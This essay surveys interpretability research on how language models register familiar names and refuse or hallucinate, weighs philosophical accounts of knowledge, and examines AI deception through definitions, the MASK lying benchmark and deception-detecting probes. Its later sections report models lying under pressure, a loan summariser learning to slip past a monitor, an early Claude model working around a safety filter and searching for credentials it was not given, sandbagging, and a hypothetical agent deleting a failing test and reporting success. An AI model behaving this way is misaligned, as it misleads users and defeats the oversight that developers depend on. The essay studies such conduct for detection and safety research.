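A feature that responded to 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find a general feature, the researchers scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and chose the one whose lowest score across the four was highest. They found a feature for unknown names in the same way, but subtracted the rate for known names from the rate for unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma model, the known-name feature responded to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "20 Angry Men".

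The features' activity had almost no correlation with how predictable a token was, which suggests that they don't just reflect how much easier famous names may be to predict from the words before them. The features make mistakes. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name feature responded to between 53 and 76 per cent of titles, depending on the model, and the known-name feature to between 6 and 22 per cent.

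Steering showed that the features influence what the models do. Adding the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The known-name feature had less effect, though it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. Effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, where the known-name feature didn't reduce refusals at all.

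Part of the explanation is that the unknown-name feature reduces attention to the name in later parts of the network. Those parts normally retrieve facts associated with the name, so the feature interferes with recall as well as with the decision to answer.

### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. In the graph, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress that group, and Claude says "Basketball".

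When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Claude named sports, including chess, more or less at random. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made Claude reply with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be strong to have much effect, so the graph probably leaves out part of the mechanism.

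The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the known-name features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them heavily, Claude eventually declined that question too.

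Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that such errors can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy case is slightly different. The paper Claude attributed to him was a sensible guess only because he works on deep learning, so Claude had evidently stored something about him, but it seems to have lacked information about which papers he wrote. A signal that a name is familiar can't distinguish the questions Claude can answer about Karpathy from the ones it can't.

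Familiarity does not explain every invented answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists, and in every setting the models gave fewer wrong answers when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one GPT setting, the rate of wrong answers fell from 13.5 to 8.2 per cent. The more likely cause was an association between a particular scientist and an award, institution or field, which could override the detail in the question that ruled that scientist out.

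### Do models decline when they lack the answer?

Recent work suggests that signals of familiarity are common but that models make poor use of them. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four sizes of the Polish model Bielik about famous, obscure and invented athletes. A simple measure of how concentrated the model's activity was, taken before it produced a word, separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. But in 2,520 answers, the models declined to answer twice and hedged once.

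Larger and newer models also treat some unfamiliar names as familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 per cent of invented names.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly a model leans towards answering a question $x$ before it writes anything:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{decline}}(x)$$

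Here $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the model's score for the most likely first token of an answer, and $z_{\text{decline}}$ is its score for the most likely first token of a reply such as "I don't know". Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, $\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models did distinguish them from answerable ones. They still favoured answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the network that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to outweigh them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models fail to act on information they have.

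Lindsey and colleagues found almost the opposite in Claude, which declines by default unless familiarity overrides that default. The two findings may be compatible, since the models differ and most of Nguyen and colleagues' questions were unanswerable for other reasons, such as a missing document.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that declining to answer shows much self-knowledge in small models. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, declined 147 of 784 questions, and all 147 were about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the questions about such events mentioned a year. The model never declined a question about obscure earlier facts, though it got about two thirds of those questions wrong. It seems to have learned to decline when a question mentions a recent date, rather than when it lacks the answer.

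Kazei also steered the model in one direction, which made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals. But only about a third of them ended up as refusals, the same share as when Kazei forced the opening words. Steering the model the other way turned most refusals into made-up answers and left correct answers unchanged. The direction therefore controls whether the model starts to answer and has little to do with what the model has stored.

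### Concept, recognition, information and knowledge

It would be easy to describe the Karpathy case by saying that Claude "knows" Karpathy, but that word can cover several different things.

Claude may have a concept of Karpathy, a representation it can use to think about him in particular. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish having a concept from connecting it to facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. On Fodor's account, someone who overhears the name "Karpathy" and wonders who he is already has the concept, because they can think about him despite knowing almost nothing about him. The known-name feature also responds to LeBron James and to films, so it isn't a concept of Karpathy and at most represents familiarity.

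Recognising a name doesn't guarantee having facts about its bearer. Ferrando and colleagues' experiment couldn't separate the two, because they defined known names as those whose facts the models got right and discarded the borderline cases. Brzezinka's experiment can separate them. Names of famous athletes stood out in all four sizes of Bielik, but the models, from smallest to largest, gave fully correct answers about only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes. Under a more lenient standard, the figures were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented medals, so they had some true information.

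A model can also store true information and fail to use it. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) traces several mistakes about well-known subjects in which a model gave a false answer with a probability of at least 0.97 while its later layers suppressed the right one. Other mistakes look the same in the model's output, but in those cases the model had apparently never stored the right answer.

Something that stores a true answer and gives it when asked may still not know it, as with the dictionary. Philosophers disagree about what else knowledge requires, and their accounts are easiest to compare on a case where the answer is right by accident.

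### A lucky answer

Suppose Claude had answered the question about Karpathy with "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", a paper he did write, but had stored nothing about who wrote it. The familiar name suppressed the refusal, as before, and Claude picked a well-known title from his field. Assume also that Claude can have beliefs and that this answer expresses one.

The traditional account defines knowledge as justified true belief. Claude's belief is true, so it is knowledge if it is also justified. If justification requires evidence about who wrote the paper, Claude has none and has made a lucky guess. But one could argue that familiarity is a reason for confidence, if a name usually feels familiar when the answer is available. Claude's belief would then be justified and count as knowledge on this account, which seems wrong.

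Edmund Gettier made this kind of problem famous in 1963. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) retells an example in which John sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is standing out of sight in the same field. John has a justified true belief, but he doesn't know that there is a sheep in the field. If familiarity can justify a belief, Claude also has a justified true belief without knowledge.

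Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman hold that knowledge must come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Claude's answer about Michael Jordan plausibly qualifies, because Claude retrieves a stored fact. Guessing a famous title in someone's field is much less reliable, so the lucky answer doesn't qualify.

The difficulty is that the same answer can be described as the product of many different processes. If the process is "answering questions when the name is familiar", it may be reliable in a large model and very unreliable in a small one. Brzezinka's largest model would score 45 or 79 per cent on famous athletes, depending on how strictly its answers are marked. Philosophers have to argue about which process matters in people, mostly without seeing it, whereas researchers can at least check whether Claude got the title from stored information about Karpathy or from an association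 with deep learning. That would favour the narrower description of the process, although it couldn't settle how general the description should be.

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson treats knowing as a basic mental state rather than as belief plus other ingredients, and holds that only what is true can be known. He explains belief in terms of knowledge, so that believing something is roughly treating it as if one knew it. He gives no list of conditions for knowledge, but he accepts that someone who knows something couldn't easily have been wrong in a similar case. Claude could easily have been wrong, and in the real case it was. So the lucky answer, though true, is a failed attempt at knowing.

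All three accounts require truth, so no feature inside a model can be enough for knowledge. If a footballer changes clubs overnight, a model that knew yesterday which club he played for doesn't know today, even if nothing in the model has changed. A defender of the traditional account can still look inside the model for belief and justification, and check separately whether the belief is true. Williamson denies that knowledge can be divided this way, so on his account there may be no internal component of knowledge to find in the model.

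Williamson also holds that one should assert only what one knows. Claude's default refusal looks rather like an attempt to follow this rule, with familiarity used in place of knowledge. This fails in the Karpathy mistake, where Claude was familiar with the name but answered without knowing the answer.

### Which definition do people accept?

Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists, on five definitions of knowledge. The most popular was Linda Zagzebski's virtue account, which requires a belief to come from aiming at the truth. It was favoured by 62 per cent of philosophers and 57 per cent of computer scientists, compared with 47 and 57 per cent for justified true belief. The lucky answer isn't knowledge by Zagzebski's standard either, because it is right by accident.

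The definition that Fierro and colleagues attribute to Williamson was the least popular, and 84 per cent of philosophers rejected it. But they describe his view as making truth relative to the knower, and apply it to a model by asking whether a statement is in its "knowledge bank". Since a bank could contain falsehoods and Williamson insists that knowledge is always true, this result is little evidence of how popular his actual view is.

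When asked whether language models know things now, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31 per cent said no and 34 per cent said yes. In both groups, more people thought that models could know things in theory than thought they do now, including 55 per cent of the computer scientists.

Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about platypuses, and it answered that they are mammals, that they lay eggs and that mammals don't lay eggs. Because these answers conflict, the model didn't know that platypuses are mammals under a definition that requires true beliefs to be fully consistent with one another. It did know this under the justified-true-belief definition, because it could explain step by step why they are mammals.

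Neither verdict is very secure. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, because they mean that mammals generally don't. A model's explanation may also misdescribe how it reached its answer. Claude, for example, wrongly said that it had added two numbers by carrying the one.

### Lacking the concept of knowledge

In *Language Models Cannot Reliably Distinguish Belief from Knowledge and Fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested whether models understand what knowledge is, rather than how much they know. They gave 24 models 13,000 questions about who believes or knows what, based on both true and false statements. In one task, a user states a belief and asks the model whether the user holds it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false.

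GPT-4o was right 98.2 per cent of the time when the belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. Many models also didn't reliably apply the rule that only truths can be known. For example, "Mary knows that the bridge is closed" implies that the bridge is closed.

These results don't show that the models lack knowledge. A three-year-old can know where her shoes are without being able to explain how knowing differs from believing, and a model could know thousands of facts about bridges while misusing the word "know". GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 may have done badly on false beliefs partly because they had the correct information and answered questions about the user's beliefs as if they were about the world.

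The failure would matter more to someone who agrees with Davidson that believing anything requires the concept of belief. A model without that concept would have no beliefs, and so on most accounts no knowledge either. But the newer models in the study were right about 95 per cent of the time when the false belief belonged to a third person, compared with 62.6 per cent when it belonged to the user. A model with no concept of belief should struggle with both. A habit of correcting users would explain the gap better. The models Suzgun and colleagues tested are old enough that current ones may no longer have this habit.

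## Deception and features for lying

Templeton and colleagues searched Claude 3 Sonnet's features for ones that might matter for safety. They found one that responds to people pretending or lying about what they have done, and others that respond to betrayal, to people who bide their time until they can act, and to things that seem harmless but are dangerous. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, so these features alone do not show that Claude is a liar.

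### Knowing what a lie is

The text that activates these features most strongly seems to come largely from stories and online discussions. For example, the feature for biding one's time responds to text about a character who has waited years for the perfect moment to take revenge. A model has to keep track of who is lying to whom to predict the next line of a spy film or help people recognise scams. We should therefore expect such features in any model that has learned from human writing, whether or not the model is honest. A model would also need something like a concept of lying to follow an instruction not to lie.

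Some of the features also cover more than dishonesty. One for secrecy responds to undercover operations, but also to the suggestion that someone could have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym, which is discreet but not dishonest. When the researchers set this feature to five times its highest normal value and gave Claude a scratchpad to reason in, Claude planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. So activating the feature can cause Claude to plan a lie. But the researchers forced the activity, as they did when Claude claimed to be a bridge, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude makes such plans without steering.

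In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Without any steering, Claude said it had, although a model of this kind can't erase part of a conversation. A feature for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the researchers set that feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Raising a feature for honesty had a similar effect. These results show how to change Claude's answer, but they don't explain why Claude gave it. Claude may have been misleading the user, or it may have taken "forget" as a request not to mention the word again, as a person might.

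A model could also mislead someone without activating any feature for lying. One has to know what deception requires to judge whether a false statement is deceptive.

### Three definitions

On a common philosophical definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. A liar states something she believes to be false and intends her listener to accept it, but she doesn't deceive him if he isn't fooled. People can also deceive without lying. For example, a hotel owner who knows that the bridge has just closed can mislead a guest by truthfully saying, "I drove across it this morning."

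Under this definition, a deceiver typically believes the opposite of what the victim comes to believe. The deceiver must also intend that someone else *believe* something, which seems to require the concept of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that measuring a model's beliefs will help to detect deception, but if a model's states don't meet standards for belief such as theirs, the model has no beliefs for its statements to contradict.

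Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) that refers only to behaviour. An agent deceives a target about a proposition $\phi$ if:

1. the agent intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false;
3. the agent doesn't believe $\phi$.

Belief here is a pattern of choice. Let $D$ be what someone actually does, and let $D_{\phi}$ and $D_{\neg\phi}$ be what they would have done after observing that $\phi$ was true or that it was false. They believe $\phi$ if

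$$D = D_{\phi} \quad\text{and}\quad D \neq D_{\neg\phi}$$

An agent intends an outcome, roughly, if it would have been willing to act differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, illustrate this with a game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its strength and either defends or retreats. An enemy sees this choice but not the army's strength, and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

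The army does best to defend every time. The enemy then learns nothing from seeing the army defend, but does best to hold off because the army is probably strong. If a weak army retreated, the enemy would attack and the army would get 1 point instead of 2. A weak army that defends therefore meets all three conditions. The enemy falsely believes that the army is strong, because it holds off, as it would if it saw that the army was strong, and would attack if it saw that the army was weak. The weak army defends to prevent an attack, since it would retreat and get 3 points if the enemy were certain to hold off anyway. The army doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it observed about its own strength.

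By the same test, the army doesn't believe that it is weak either, even though it has observed its own weakness. This result is odd, but it means that an agent can deceive without believing the opposite of what it conveys. The agent doesn't need the concept of belief, since it only has to intend the target to make a particular decision.

Biologists who study animal signals often require even less. They may call a signal deceptive if it benefits the sender by making the receiver respond as though something false were true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. Its lowest level is passive deception, such as a stick insect's camouflage. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances but needs no plan, as when a threatened opossum plays dead. Tactical deception depends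 on what the deceiver expects the victim to think, as when a poker player bluffs. Only tactical deception seems to need beliefs or the concept of belief.

### One false answer

Suppose that a driver asks a travel assistant about the Golden Gate Bridge, and it answers that the bridge is open when the bridge is in fact closed. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **A mistake.** The assistant's traffic report is an hour old.
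- **A role.** The driver is passing the time and has asked the assistant to play a taxi driver who lies to his passengers.
- **A trained habit.** People gave reassuring answers higher ratings during training, and the assistant now describes every road as open, whatever the traffic report shows.
- **A lie.** The assistant has read that the bridge is closed. It has the goal of bringing customers to a café beside the bridge, and works out that the driver will come if she thinks she can cross.

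| Explanation | Common definition | Ward's definition | Signalling definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Not deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| Role | Not deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| Trained habit | Not deception | Unclear | Deception |
| Lie | Deception | Deception | Deception |

The assistant's mistake isn't deception, even on Ward's definition. The assistant would have answered differently if it had received news of the closure, so it believes that the bridge is open. Playing the taxi driver isn't deception either, because the driver knows that it's a game.

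The definitions disagree about the habit. The driver ends up with a false belief, and the assistant doesn't share it, since it would give the same answer whatever it read. Under Ward's definition, the question is then whether the assistant intends to influence her. If the habit is rigid, the assistant would call the bridge open even if she were certain to come anyway, so it seems to have no such intention. But the agents in Sahbane and colleagues' experiments learn their strategies through training, so one could instead ask what the assistant would have learned from raters who were satisfied with any answer. It would probably not have picked up the habit, which then looks intentional. Ward's definition gives a clear answer only after one decides whether learning something different in training counts as choosing differently.

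Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications, which a second copy of the model then approved or rejected. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to conceal its reasons, or just acquired a tendency to write harsher summaries for some applicants. Smith and colleagues, who discuss this case, expect that it just acquired the tendency, because the task was so narrow, but they say that finding out would take further investigation.

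One way to test for deception is to change what the model knows about its audience. If a dog that wants to play whines at the door as though it needs to go out, one can see whether it changes tactics when its owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, an assistant that was lying to bring the driver to the café should have no reason to tell her that the bridge is open once she mentions that she has just seen the barriers, whereas an assistant with a rigid habit would still say it.

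### What models say under pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure lying on a large scale. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is intended to be accepted as true. In each of their 1,500 human-written examples, a "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to make a false claim, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. The researchers then ask the model neutrally about the same fact three times. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions to check that its answers are consistent. They count the model as lying if its claim under pressure contradicts a consistent neutral answer, but not if it dodges the question or its neutral answers are inconsistent.

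By this measure, the models lied often. Grok 2 did so in 63.0 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. None of the leading models plotted was openly honest in more than 46 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so ignorance alone doesn't explain the lying in this test. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, and another language model did the scoring. Its verdicts matched the researchers' own on 86.4 per cent of the 150 examples they labelled by hand.

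MASK is good at separating mistakes from the other explanations, because a model that is mistaken will usually be wrong under neutral questioning too. It is less good at separating lies from roles and habits. Ren and colleagues say that they build the intention to mislead into the examples and don't check for it. In one of the six categories, they don't ask about the model's belief either. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the prompts in this category state the relevant facts, so the test assumes that the model believes them.

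One of these prompts casts the model as a secret service agent who guards documents beneath the White House. The president asks whether everything is secure after an incident that only the agent knows about. When Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it assured the president that the documents were safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in the White House.

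They then asked four Google models whether various prompts looked like ones they would see in real use. All except the oldest, Gemma 3, judged most of the MASK categories much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked what job a prompt's writer probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. These questions may have drawn the models' attention to how artificial the prompts were, so we can't be sure that a model notices this when nobody asks.

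Ren and colleagues have some evidence on the other side. After GPT-4o had answered the pressure prompts, they released it from its role and asked whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched the researchers' labels in 83.6 per cent of the cases they had classed as lies or honest answers. GPT-4o could therefore usually tell that it had made a false claim. But this doesn't show that it had tried to deceive anyone, since an actor can also say after a play that his lines were false.

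Some MASK examples are less like role-play. If a user asks a model for a false press release that looks ready to publish, the user knows that the claims are false, but people who read the release will not. The model may be helping the user deceive other people, which is quite unlike writing a scene in which a guard lies to a president.

### Why labelled examples are scarce

Building a lie detector requires examples that are certainly lies and others that are certainly honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough certain examples of lies, at least for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. This is partly because a model may say something false out of habit or because it is playing a role, and a prompt meant to make it lie may instead change what it believes.

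They told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, this difficulty disappeared. After the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing was almost always enough to make it identify itself as Gemini again. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere. Ren and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by leaving out prompts that give new evidence for a false claim.

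A wrong answer by itself can be misleading evidence of deception. In an early version of another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question, demands a single letter in reply, and adds that the right answer would help him build a weapon. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, as a deceiver might, but then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. This was apparently a compromise between refusing and obeying the instruction to answer with one letter.

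The clearest labels for deception come from models that reason in writing before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, there is little room for doubt. But a detector trained on such cases may learn to recognise only the written plan. It would then fail on a model that deceived people without writing its plan down, which is when a detector would matter most.

Smith and colleagues trace these difficulties to a general problem with ascribing beliefs. We can usually work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we roughly know what it wants. With a language model, we are unsure both what it believes and what it wants. If the model only talks, we also have no actions to compare with what it says. Agents that carry out tasks may be better subjects. For example, if a coding agent reports that every test passed, but the record shows that it deleted the one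 that failed, its actions contradict its report.

### Probes for deception

Despite these problems, some probes have done well. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained several on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), describes how one of these probes was trained. Goldowsky-Dill's team took true statements about science and put each one after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest. The probe learned to tell from the model's activations which instruction preceded the statement.

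They then tried their probes on quite different behaviour, such as concealing insider trading from a manager or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they also tried probes made from sparse autoencoder features, the kind of features that Templeton and colleagues found. An ordinary linear classifier was better than these probes at telling deceptive answers from unrelated text, and about as good at telling deceptive answers from honest ones.

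*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated the work and got matching results. The probe ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one 96.3 per cent of the time. When its threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers, the probe detected 86.7 per cent of the deceptive ones.

If lies are rare, a probe with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can flag more honest answers than deceptive ones. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive and the probe detects 87 per cent of them. It would catch 87 deceptive answers and also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged answers would be deceptive.

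Later tests suggest that such probes may not be detecting deception itself. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered every question twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant. In Llama, the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions ranked true answers above false ones 86 per cent of the time. But all the false answers came after instructions to play a character and none of the true ones did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. When both kinds of answer followed the same character instructions, the figure fell to 44 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

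They suspected that many probes respond to whether the model is following instructions. To test this, they gave it a simple sum and required the answer in square brackets, then supplied either a correct answer in round brackets or a wrong answer in square brackets. The same probe gave the correct answer the more honest score only 17 per cent of the time. Most of the other probes they tested also tended to score the wrong answer in square brackets as more honest.

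Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to answer falsely, so that following instructions did not always mean telling the truth. It scored 98 per cent on the original comparison in Llama and also 98 per cent when both kinds of answer followed the same instructions. Better training data can therefore remove some of the confusion. But this probe detects statements that are false by the model's usual standards, and a model can make such statements without deceiving the user, as when the user asks it to play a flat-earther.

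Transfer from role-play to other kinds of deception is also uneven. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in a small Llama model. The probe scored 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading tasks, but only 0.61 on deliberate underperformance, where guessing would score 0.5.

The probes in *AgentDecept* (2026) illustrate the difference between lying and registering a lie. They were meant to detect when AI agents falsified something during a task. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the record of Gemini's actions. The probe for falsification ranked cases correctly 97.9 per cent of the time, but it caught only 56.8 per cent of falsifications at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. GLM hadn't falsified anything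 itself, but its activations distinguished records of falsification from other records, much as Claude's features distinguish stories about liars from other stories. This could be very useful for checking agents' work, but it can't show what was happening inside Gemini.

### Features in recent Claude models

By 2026 Anthropic was using features to monitor models during training. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how Anthropic chose features for deception and other worrying behaviour and flagged transcripts in which one of them was unusually active. Anthropic then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the behaviour or writing fiction about it. Someone still has to check what the model was doing, because a feature for deception can also be active when the model isn't deceiving anyone.

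In one case, an early version of the model tried to put a risky setting into a program, and a safety filter blocked it. The model agreed that the filter was right, but left a place in the program where the user could add the setting. As it wrote this, features for evasion, secrecy and breaking rules were active, although the text mentioned none of them. This is better evidence than a response to a story, because the model itself was getting around a restriction while the features were active. But a second method, which turns activations into verbal descriptions, suggested that the model considered its solution legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the model's circumvention of a check, but not a belief that this was wrong. The verbal descriptions can contain invented details, so neither method settles whether the model believed it was doing something wrong.

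Strengthening a feature for bad behaviour can prevent the behaviour. In one case, a model had searched a computer for login credentials that nobody had given it. When researchers strongly increased a feature for unsafe code, the model usually stopped, pointed out the danger and refused to continue. When they pushed the feature below zero, it also stopped searching but continued the task by ordinary means. In some other situations, a moderate increase made bad behaviour more common and a larger one made it less common. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both an act and the fact that it is bad. A person's concept of lying can similarly help her to lie and also make her feel guilty about it.

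The broader findings about deception were fairly reassuring. Anthropic had the base model and the finished model continue transcripts cut off just before some misbehaviour, and deception and concealment were slightly less common in the finished model. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes rare cases of active concealment by earlier versions, but it found no dangerous, coherent goals behind them. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. These are mostly judgements about behaviour, and they depend on the tests having given the models an occasion to deceive.

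### Should we call it deception?

Since it is doubtful that these systems have beliefs, some caution about the word "deception" seems reasonable. The word suggests that a system is hiding an opinion and has a reason to hide it. A reader who learns that GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent of cases will probably not guess that it was writing dialogue for a fictional guard. The word can also suggest the wrong remedy. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure a habit such as flattery and train it away, whereas a model that deceives strategically might behave well whenever its input looks like a test. When they discuss detectors, they therefore use the term only for strategic cases, though they accept that the other cases can do harm.

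The opposite worry is that a strict definition will exclude dangerous behavior. Someone who holds that deception requires belief, and that language models have no beliefs, must conclude that no model has ever deceived anyone, even one that hides a failed test from the engineers who rely on it. Von Klinski and colleagues give a practical reason for using "lying" broadly, since users receive the same false information whatever led the model to produce it. An applicant who loses a loan because of a slanted summary suffers the same loss whether the slant was deliberate or habitual.

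The biologists' scale lets researchers use the word "deception" without first deciding whether a model has beliefs. They can call the loan summaries deceptive in the way an opossum playing dead is deceptive, and leave open whether there was a plan behind them. To call a model's deception tactical, they would need evidence that its false statements depend on what its audience already thinks. They can test for this by varying what they tell the model about the audience, and an interpretationist might count a positive result as evidence of belief too.
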